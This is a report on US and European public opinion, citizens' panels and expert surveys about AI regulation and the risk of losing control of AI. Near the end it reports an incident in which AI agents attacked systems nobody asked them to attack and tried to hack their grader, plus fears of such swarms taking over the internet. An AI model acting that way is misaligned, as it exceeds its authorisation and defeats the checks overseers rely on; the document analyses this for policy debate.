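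People can want a government to act and still expect it to act badly, as many do with taxes or policing. This leads them to look for other regulators. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, the top three choices to decide how such AI develops were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth.

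The two parties now seem closer on regulation than they were. In the Rutgers University survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated, a gap of five points. The gap was 34 points when Monmouth asked about a proposed agency, though the different wording may explain part of the narrowing. The Rutgers survey also found that majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation after their confidence in AI had shifted in opposite directions. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI would act in the public interest rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans and fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats.

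Even popular rules may do little about loss of control. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about letting government experts test the most advanced models before release, to check whether they could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons, nuclear attacks or "other dangerous uses". These are nearly all dangers of misuse, so a model could pass every such test and still fail to shut down when ordered to.

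### Slow down, stop or ban

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, 63% said so and only 2% said it was moving too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September, after the leaders of several AI companies had publicly called for a slowdown, the Associated Press and NORC found that 64% thought it was moving too fast and 8% too slowly. Those calls don't seem to have created this view, since it was about as common in February. In a 2023 poll included in Public Citizen's memo, 72% of voters already preferred to slow AI development.

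The share of people who want to stop AI development altogether is harder to measure because it depends on what other options a poll offers. When a Quinnipiac University poll offered four options in September 2026, 30% said AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. That same month, CBS News reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

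Advocacy groups and political pollsters have reported much more support for stopping AI development. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it.

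A June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters helps explain the difference. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked them to choose between two policies at a time. They preferred required safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but preferred a temporary ban to no regulation at all by 63% to 17%.

| Proposal | Alternative | Share choosing the pause or ban |
|---|---|---|
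| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Data for Progress) | Opposing the bill | 68% |
| Temporary ban (AI Policy Institute) | No regulation | 63% |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Slowing down, or two other options | 30% |
| Ban on more powerful systems (AI Policy Institute) | Required safety standards | 21% |

At least 42% of the voters polled by the AI Policy Institute must have chosen a ban in one pair of options but not in the other. They thought a ban was better than nothing but worse than enforceable rules. The 68% in the Data for Progress poll probably includes many people like this, since people answering a yes-or-no question about a bill can't choose a milder form of action.

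The AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution, and its result favours the required safeguards that its report promotes. It described those safeguards in some detail, which may have made them sound more practical than the ban. But the Quinnipiac University Poll has no such agenda, and its respondents also mostly preferred the milder option when the poll offered one.

The Sanders and Casar bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so voters who liked only one had to accept or reject both. The bill is unusual in directly targeting loss of control, because it would outlaw superintelligent programs capable of surpassing human thought and "resisting human attempts to shut them down". Seventy-two percent of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported it.

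In late September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% expected that humans would keep little or no control over it. At least 19% must have held both views, and the true overlap is probably much larger, since expecting to lose control of something is a good reason not to want it built.

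More voters supported a law against superintelligence in one poll than opposed building it in the other. This is odd because some of the people who dislike a thing usually don't want to outlaw it. The most likely explanation is that the bill's temporary pause and promised safety rules attracted voters who had no firm view about a permanent ban.

### From the machine to the company

On Slashdot in the 2000s, people mostly discussed safeguards in or around the machine, such as the Three Laws, an isolated network or an off switch. In polls since 2022, the remedy is usually a requirement that a government or another outside body would impose on a company.

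Much of this change comes from who was asking. Programmers arguing among themselves tend to think about design, whereas pollsters ask about policies that a legislature could pass. Anyone can have an opinion about whether a company should have to install an off switch, even though few respondents could judge whether a particular one would work. If a pollster had asked Americans in 2000 whether robot makers should meet independent safety standards, most would probably have said yes, rather than reacting with the hostility that some Slashdot readers showed to Joy's proposal to relinquish research.

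Some of the change is probably real. In 2000 nobody was close to building a machine that could escape control, so there was no company to blame or regulate. By 2026 there were several such companies, and most Americans distrust their famous leaders. When Civiqs let people explain in their own words why AI was unsafe, many complained about companies and regulators without being prompted.

The newer remedies can also include the older ones. The law in Pew's 2017 question would have put a person with working controls inside each vehicle. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) mentions a "guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems", which is the simplest idea from the 2000s with a guarantee added. The main weakness of the safeguards proposed on Slashdot was that nothing forced every builder to include them. Outside rules would help with that, but they wouldn't make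 a badly designed switch work.

### Does support survive a harder question?

Quinnipiac's question about safety standards presented slower development as a drawback, but 77% of respondents in the same poll wanted companies to slow down or stop. The words "even if it slows down AI development" may therefore have made the standards more attractive to those respondents. The same applies to a Gallup result that Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans, Ted Cruz and Big Tech Want to* (2025) cites, in which 80% wanted the government to put AI safety first even if development slowed.

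Support is lower when the alternative offers something people want. In the Rutgers University survey, 59% thought the government should regulate AI strictly because of its potential risks, while 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation. That margin is still more than two to one, but much smaller than 86% to 9%. The word "strictly" probably also put some people off. None of these questions involves a personal loss, such as a higher electricity bill or a later cure for a relative's illness, and support might fall further if one did.

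Politicians' most common argument against slowing down AI is competition with China. President Trump has made this argument, but it persuades only a minority of voters. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages potential risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose the careful approach and 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

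Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* reports a similar result from an earlier AI Policy Institute poll, in which 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to racing ahead. But being careful there meant withholding tools that terrorists or foreign adversaries could exploit, so someone whose greatest fear was China could choose caution for that reason.

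People also gave competing with China less weight when they rated each goal separately. In the poll by the Associated Press and NORC, slightly fewer than half considered it highly important, while about 8 in 10 said the same of human control. Republicans cared more about competition than Democrats did, and fewer of them thought AI was developing too fast (54%, compared with 76% of Democrats). Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, objected to the reasoning behind competing with China, which she summarised as "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

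These polls show that mentioning China doesn't eliminate support for caution, but people who chose the careful option may have assumed that American companies would stay ahead anyway. To learn whether people would accept losing the lead to China, a pollster would have to ask whether they would still want the United States to slow down if that meant China would build the most powerful systems first.

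Indifference may be a more serious obstacle to turning these majorities into law. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. Half the voters thought AI was moving too fast, but AI came last when they ranked 13 issues they cared about. The result is more believable because the organisation would presumably have preferred a higher ranking.

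A legislator risks very little by ignoring a view that most voters hold but few vote on. The list may understate AI's political weight, though, because AI can also affect votes through other issues. Common Dreams reports that local opposition to data centres came to dominate the 2026 election season, and a voter angry about a data centre might think of it as a matter of electricity prices. Other people care about AI but see nothing they could do about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who told the Associated Press that AI might take his job, brought up *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

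## What do people conclude after deliberating about AI?

The best-documented deliberative panels since 2022 recommended little about keeping AI under human control, either because their members thought other problems were more pressing or because nobody asked them about it. Such panels ought to show what people think about losing control of AI once they know more about it, since members have several days and can question experts. Poll respondents have a few seconds to decide how important human control is, and nobody explains what it would involve.

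### How a panel works

Organisers usually invite a large number of people and draw the panel by lot from those willing to take part, as *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) explains. They often adjust the draw so that the panel resembles the population in age, sex and level of education. Experts then give talks and answer questions, small groups of members discuss what they have heard, and the whole panel agrees on recommendations for politicians or companies.

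Panels typically reach high agreement. Evidence and discussion may change people's minds, but a group with a deadline may also look for wording that nobody objects to. A statement that AI should serve people will pass easily, while a ban on superintelligence might divide the panel. A panel's published text can therefore leave out a fear that many of its members hold.

Even when a panel represents the population perfectly, organisers can also influence its conclusions through the questions they ask and the speakers they invite. For example, a panel might consider an AI agent that runs a power grid. If the organisers ask how the agent could cut bills, and invite the company that built it, members will probably recommend using it with a few safeguards. If they ask whether anyone could switch the agent off, and invite engineers it once locked out, members will probably recommend a manual override.

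Petit and Oleart (2026) argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that something like this happened at two European panels on technology that they observed. "Citizenwashing" is their word for giving the impression that the public helped make a decision when its views had no real chance of changing it. They look for it in how organisers present the subject and run the sessions, and in how closely the results match existing policy. They also object that such panels keep members away from trade unions, parties and campaign groups, which might challenge the organisers' assumptions.

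### Forty people in French-speaking Switzerland

EPFL, a federal technology university in Lausanne, held one of the best-documented panels with the University of Geneva in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the recipients, 734 filled in a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those offered to give up two weekends. The 40 members came from these volunteers, who made up 2.5% of those contacted.

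The organisers corrected some of the resulting imbalance by giving some volunteers a better chance of selection. University graduates made up 49% of the volunteers but 37.5% of the final group. The draw could not correct for volunteers being more interested in AI than the thousands of people who never replied.

On the first day, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained how AI developed, how it works and what Swiss researchers were doing with it. Two members of parliament discussed regulation, data security and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology. Salathé and Olga Baranova of the Swiss organisation CH++ spoke on the second day. Members then identified eight groups of issues, cut them to five on the third day, and wrote their proposals on the fourth.

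The five issues were the role of the state, access and education, work, distinguishing human creations from AI output, and responsible practices. Members proposed a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, an independent audit body and a task force against cybercrime. EPFL counts 20 proposals, although its English translation lists only 19.

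In one proposal, members asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. EPFL ran the assembly and supplied its main speaker, so it may have influenced the proposal. Members might well have asked for the money anyway, because 57% of the people who answered the questionnaire trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. In an exit survey, members gave EPFL's team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, which shows that they noticed little bias but doesn't rule it out.

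### What "human control" meant

EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, a web page that summarises the report, describes the proposals as centred on privacy, transparency and "meaningful human control", though none of the proposals uses the last phrase. The closest passage is in the preamble, which the organisers based on remarks members made at the end of the assembly. Under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", members reject AI making decisions in their place. They call for limits on how far AI systems can decide things on their own, and for "control rather than dependence".

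The rest of the text suggests that the members were mainly thinking of people's control over their own lives. They wanted everyone to be free not to use AI, worried about young people becoming dependent on it, and urged people to keep human friends. One proposal would give more money to sports clubs, scouts and theatres. Their concern that people keep making their own choices is closer to the fear of over-dependence than to the fear of a machine that ignores orders.

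Limits on autonomous decisions would also make loss of control less likely, because an agent that has to wait for permission has fewer chances to do something nobody can stop. But none of the members' proposals would put those limits into effect. None requires an off switch or a test of whether a system obeys instructions, and none names anyone who could order a shutdown. The audit body might do some of this, though its stated task is to check ethical compliance and good practice.

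Participants in a public dialogue on AI skills conducted for the UK government used similar language. They wanted clear guidelines for human oversight and control wherever organisations introduced AI, partly so that people would not lose key skills in healthcare and education. Keeping those skills would help if an AI system broke down, but might not help if the system resisted the people overseeing it.

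### Did the Swiss members worry about AI escaping control?

In the questionnaire, 63% of the 734 respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59% who were as concerned about job losses. Many of the 40 members probably had the first concern when they arrived. If they resembled the respondents, about 25 of them did.

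Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. "The prevention of uncontrolled or dangerous AI" received 21.3% of all choices, while preventing unemployment and supporting workers received 9.1%. EPFL reports that privacy received 36.4% of choices and was chosen by 68% of respondents. At the same ratio, about 40% of respondents chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, and about 17% chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers. The assembly's five issues nevertheless included work but not uncontrolled AI.

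The contrast is a little weaker than it looks. "Dangerous" AI could include AI that criminals use, and the assembly did address cybercrime. Members agreed to keep their group discussions confidential, so they may also have talked about runaway AI without recording it. On the third day they merged some issues and set one aside as a separate theme, which the final report doesn't name. Loss of control could have been that theme or part of another, or nobody may have mentioned it.

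### Other panels since 2022

The People's Panel on AI met in England in November 2023, in the same week as the British government's AI Safety Summit, which discussed loss of control. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023) announced that the Sortition Foundation would select 12 members at random. The members went to public events around the summit and followed the news from it.

*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists the panel's seven recommendations, which include a global governing body for AI and training for people whose work AI changes. The panel also suggested a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, whose contents could be shared openly after something went wrong. This could help people understand a failure and perhaps prevent the next one, but it couldn't stop the failure it recorded.

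Members also said they had wanted to hear more that week about climate change, the power of technologists, the current harms of social media, and "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction". The word "weapon" suggests misuse, though they may also have had in mind a machine acting by itself. After a week of hearing about extreme dangers, they had not dismissed the subject and wanted more practical answers to it.

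In 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government brought together 60 citizens over three weekends. The foreign ministry chose AI as the theme. According to Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, the members produced a vision of what is desirable in AI instead of a list of recommendations. One of their nine key messages was to keep a "human in the loop".

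They also thought people in every profession need enough knowledge to "take over from AI-based systems in the event of a failure", such as a cyberattack or a power cut, according to the Belgian presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). This is a remedy for over-dependence on AI, as training new dispatchers would be for the imaginary power grid.

Petit and Oleart observed this panel and one other. They argue that it served to build support for European policies that technology companies had helped to shape, especially investment in digital technology. Members did want Europe to invest more in AI, but they also said that the power of a few AI companies was unsustainable and could endanger democracy. Press Club Brussels notes that their concerns about deepfakes and the environment went beyond what European policy covered. If the organisers were steering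 the panel, they still left members some room to disagree.

American panels had narrower subjects. In 2023, 40 randomly selected people spent eight days on video calls in the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence. Zhang (2024) reports in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that they heard from eight computer scientists and ethicists about AI systems that use browsing histories, health records, images of faces and government data. Most members wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who is accountable when AI causes harm. The assembly's agenda included nothing as deadly as the catastrophic AI failure in the 2018 survey of Americans, which Baobao Zhang co-wrote.

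Stanford University ran two larger exercises in autumn 2025. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes one in October, in which 254 people discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions about people, for example in hiring or housing. The lab also surveyed 340 people who didn't take part. This is useful because if both groups change their minds equally, the cause is probably the news rather than the deliberation.

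In November, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a project whose partners included Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial matters, but became more open to it if users had safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. Requiring approval gives people control over an agent that waits for it, but an agent that finds a way around the requirement is a harder problem.

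According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions were how agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that people will use agents. A participant who thought that nobody should build highly autonomous agents could have said so in discussion, but the forum didn't ask whether such agents should be built.

### When the list included AI taking over

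The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a public input exercise that came closer to asking about loss of control. In June 2023 the project, an American non-profit, asked 1,000 Americans to complete a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in making AI safe for the public. Participants chose the ending they preferred from two at a time, and could add their own. Each ending's score depended on how often participants chose it. OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the results.

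The organisers sorted the 136 endings into 15 categories. Oversight, meaning how far people can monitor and control AI systems, had the highest average score. "Advanced AI", which included agents "taking over" or developing survival instincts, came sixth. Three of the five categories above it, including oversight, concerned ways of handling risk. Among the 11 kinds of risk, "Advanced AI" came third, behind misuse and unreliable performance and well ahead of social and economic effects such as lost jobs.

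Rogue AI ranked much lower in Anthropic's 2025 survey, where it came last and job loss came first. The wording probably explains much of the difference. A question about making AI "safe" leads people to think of accidents more readily than unemployment, while Anthropic asked what worried people personally.

The organisers also strongly influenced what people could choose. They wrote 92 of the 136 endings and removed some that participants had sent in, including a statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". They removed it because they couldn't act on it, which is understandable in an exercise meant to advise an AI company, but this meant people couldn't choose the most drastic remedy for loss of control. An ending that called for regulating AI like nuclear weapons stayed in and had the third-lowest score. The five most popular endings all came from participants, and the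 top one warned against relying too much on something people don't understand.

Participants who ranked statements on the website didn't have to hear evidence or answer objections, so they weren't deliberating, but six of them also joined a discussion with OpenAI. One feared that AI would become better than people at every decision, and that governments and others would come to rely on it, which "will make us lose control over our life". Kaczynski had made nearly the same prediction in the passage Joy quoted in 2000.

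Anthropic also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on an exercise in which 1,000 people drafted principles for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*. The project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes how it has since asked people around the world what leeway and limits agents should have. Such questions are a good way to learn how the public wants AI to behave, but principles help only if an AI follows them. Slashdot readers found the same weakness in the Three Laws of Robotics.

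One small group did discuss AI escaping control. In Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, a transcript of the discussion, someone asks whether people need to act now to design AI so that it can't get out of control. "It's not a matter of AI design. It's a matter of AI governance," a participant called Brian replies, and asks who can see the results. His reply shifts attention from the machine to its owners, much as public debate had done over two decades. The group's final recommendations, in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations*, call for a citizens' assembly to deal with unemployment and deception, among other things. The group is too small to represent the public, but its discussion shows that people can raise the question of control without answering it.

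### A Harvard audience, before and after

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard University event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who wrote it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, summarised its argument in 13 minutes. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes raising objections, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

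*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) asked people before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Permanent disempowerment is close to the strictest definition of loss of control, so the question is more relevant here than most polls about extinction.

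Among the 89 people whose two answers could be matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so just a few people moving up a range could shift the median by 20 points. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

The 15 people who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but ten people are too few to support a conclusion.

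The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their average estimate was already about 50% when they arrived. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% in answer to a similar question that didn't mention companies being unimpeded. The matched results leave out about half the audience. Those included may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, and nobody checked whether their new estimates lasted. The study also had no comparison group, and the speaker and the moderator wrote it. It is decent evidence that an hour of argument can make willing listeners somewhat more worried, but hardly any evidence of what a random group would conclude.

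The Swiss members, by contrast, said in their exit survey that they viewed AI more favourably after four days than before. The two results are compatible, since someone can like AI more and still think it might end in disaster. But learning about AI evidently doesn't make everyone more alarmed or everyone more reassured, and the effect probably depends a great deal on what people learn and from whom.

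### Did members dismiss the danger, or did nobody ask?

The table shows how much room each exercise gave to the subject.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Room for loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, England, 2023 | 12 planned | Events around the AI Safety Summit | Yes |
| Collective Intelligence Project's exercise, 2023 | 1,000 | Making AI safe for the public | Yes, 10 of 136 statements |
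| US Public Assembly, 2023 | 40 | AI systems that use four kinds of data | Very little |
| Belgium's panel, 2024 | 60 | The development of AI in the EU | Yes |
| Stanford's national deliberation, 2025 | 254 | A law on predictive algorithms | Very little |
| Stanford's forum on agents, 2025 | 503 | How people should use AI agents | Some |
| EPFL's assembly, 2025 | 40 | AI in Switzerland | Yes, members chose the issues |

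Members of the US Public Assembly and Stanford's national deliberation did not discuss loss of control, but their organisers had given them other topics, so this does not show how they ranked it. Where the subject did fit, people often raised something close to it. English panel members asked for protection against AI as a weapon of mass destruction, Belgian participants wanted people who could step in when AI fails, and Americans in the Collective Intelligence Project's exercise ranked AI taking over third among the risks.

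The Swiss assembly is the best evidence that informed people judge the danger less pressing. Its members chose their own issues, and many had probably arrived worried, yet they wrote proposals about other things. But they may have had reasons for this besides a lack of concern. They were writing mainly for Swiss society and Swiss politicians, who can do little about models that American and Chinese companies build. The organisers asked for objectives that could lead to concrete proposals, and it is easier to propose a label for human art than a way to stop a machine that ignores commands. The speakers' listed topics also did not include loss of control, so members had little information on it to draw on.

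They may also have thought the subject was for specialists. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure. An assembly could also agree in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. On this view, 40 lay people are right to leave the design of an off switch to engineers, but they could still decide how much risk of losing control is acceptable, or who may order a shutdown. Neither the Swiss nor the Stanford organisers asked their participants those questions.

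The lack of recommendations comes more from what organisers asked than from what members concluded, with Switzerland as a partial exception. A fairer test would give a random group the case for and against worrying about loss of control, along with some practical remedies to choose from. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), makes a much more ambitious proposal for a worldwide citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Landemore and Tang want it to be independent of both AI companies and governments. That would remove the most obvious sources of steering, but whoever chose the speakers could still influence the discussion.

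### Nothing to compare with the 2000s

The English and American panels met in 2023, before Belgium's, which Missions Publiques describes as the first to focus on AI. In 2019, citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester had considered when organisations should explain decisions that AI makes about people. That question has little to do with losing control of AI, so the juries can't serve as a baseline for views on that risk.

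A panel on robots from around 2004 would be far more useful. It would show what ordinary people thought about the Three Laws or an off switch after hearing from roboticists, and a later panel could repeat its questions. Without one, the panels can only be compared with online discussions such as the Slashdot threads. Slashdot readers chose to join in and argued about whatever interested them, while panel members were chosen by lottery and worked through a programme. Safeguards built into the machine hardly appear in the panels' recommendations, but the different people and format could explain that even if nobody's opinion had changed.

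## Do safety experts and the public want the same things now?

In 2026, the public and specialists in AI safety both want outsiders to check AI companies, and most people in each group want AI to advance more slowly. The two groups differ more over which dangers matter most. Surveys of "AI experts" can hide this agreement because the respondents are mostly AI researchers in general, who seem less worried about losing control of AI than the public or the safety specialists are.

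### Expert warnings from 2012 to 2026

The 2009 AAAI panel doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 people who worked on AI or its philosophy, including 29 of the most-cited AI researchers. On average, respondents gave human-level machine intelligence about a one-in-three chance of turning out bad or extremely bad for humanity, while the most-cited researchers gave it about one in five. So some experts were taking the danger seriously before Hawking and Musk made it famous in 2014.

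The researchers' open letter of January 2015 was much calmer than Hawking's and Musk's statements, and people could sign it without thinking that a disaster was likely. Its signatories, who included Horvitz and Selman, wrote largely about AI's benefits and asked for research to ensure that AI systems do what people want. An accompanying list of research topics included how to keep human control over a system once it is running.

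In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major laboratory did. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed the letter, which raised the danger of losing control of civilisation, but also propaganda and the automation of jobs, so it covered much of what worries the public.

That May, Hinton, Bengio, the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and many others signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). The statement doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction or what anyone should do about it, which probably helped it attract signatures. People could sign it whether they feared terrorists using AI to design a virus or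 a machine that nobody can switch off.

Company leaders became more specific in 2026. In January Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on AI's dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. In June Amodei proposed mandatory tests for several dangers, including loss of control, and giving the government legal power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

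On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, which might outrun people's ability to understand and control them. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that Altman and Musk backed his call the same day.

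### What 119 experts and 1,100 Germans expected

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked AI experts and the public about the same 71 short statements on what AI might do within ten years. They recruited a sample resembling the German population through a survey company and emailed about 450 AI researchers. After removing unfinished and careless responses, they had answers from 1,100 members of the public and 119 experts, 77 of them from Germany.

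Each person rated 15 of the statements, chosen at random. They judged how likely each development was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and whether it would be good or bad. Brauner and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

Averaged over all the statements, experts rated the risk at 19 and the public at 35. Experts rated usefulness at 15 and the public at −5. The researchers also used each person's ratings of risk and usefulness to predict how good or bad that person thought the developments would be. In those predictions, usefulness counted about three times as much as risk among experts and about twice as much among the public.

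| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Good or bad, experts | Good or bad, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | +57 | +34 | −6 | −29 |
| is misused by criminals | +91 | +68 | −92 | −66 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 | +3 | −34 |

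The public leaned towards thinking that people will lose control of AI, while experts leaned towards thinking they won't. The gap is 42 points, or about one step on the original six-point scale. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, but the gap is still three times its standard error of roughly 14 points. The two groups gave similar answers about how bad losing control would be, so they disagree mainly about whether it will happen.

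Oddly, the public rated the destruction of humanity no worse than AI making people lonely. Some respondents may have answered hastily or not taken the statement seriously. Careless answers pull an average towards zero, so the public may have thought extinction even less likely than −20 suggests. But carelessness can't explain the +18 for losing control, which is on the other side of zero.

Both groups thought criminal misuse of AI was very likely. Experts rated it the most likely of all 71 developments, and the public put it second, just behind self-driving cars. Experts were slightly more likely than the public to expect AI to destroy many jobs, but they didn't think this would be bad overall. This may be partly because they also expected AI to create many jobs, which the public did not.

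### Pew's comparison in the United States

In April 2025, Pew Research Center published a larger comparison, based on surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts found through AI conference programmes. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Sixty-four percent of the public expected it to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts.

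The two groups agreed much more about regulation. Fifty-eight percent of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Experts can evidently be optimistic about AI and still worry about lax regulation. Similar majorities of both groups wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, though this concerns personal choice rather than the power to shut a system down.

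### Safety specialists and other AI researchers

The German and American experts were mostly AI researchers in general. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the safety researchers had very different views from the rest. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

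| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

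The groups' views were closest on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, and much further apart on whether people could simply turn it off. Field describes two broader outlooks, in which people see AI either as a tool that its owners control or as an agent that may not obey. Slashdot readers had divided in much the same way.

The safety researchers' averages are rough. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, or only seven or eight people, judging by the published figures. Most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge for people already interested in AI safety. Only about a tenth of the experts Field emailed replied, and those who cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply.

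Field suggests that some experts doubt the danger because they don't know the research on it. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But worry could instead lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

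In a survey, Field randomly gave each expert one of four texts to read, including an extract from Joy's 2000 essay and a news article that didn't mention extinction. None clearly changed the experts' opinions, but only 87 people reached that part of the survey, about 22 per text, which is too few to detect a modest effect.

The public's views on whether people will keep control of AI seem closer to those of safety specialists than to those of AI researchers in general. This comparison is indirect, because neither of the matched surveys reports safety specialists separately. A direct comparison would require asking all three groups the same questions.

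### The safety agenda and public priorities

The safety agenda consists mainly of four kinds of work. For the imaginary agent that runs a power grid, alignment would mean training it to keep every town supplied, not just to cut costs. Evaluations would test it before release, perhaps by ordering it to stop in a simulated emergency. Monitoring would mean that people or another program watch what it does on the real grid. A safety framework would be the company's written policy on which test results require more safeguards or rule out a release.

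In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that some of this become law. He wants companies to assess their models' risks, outsiders to test and audit them, and independent evaluators to work inside the companies with employee-like access. He also wants to limit how fast AI can improve itself and, more generally, to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

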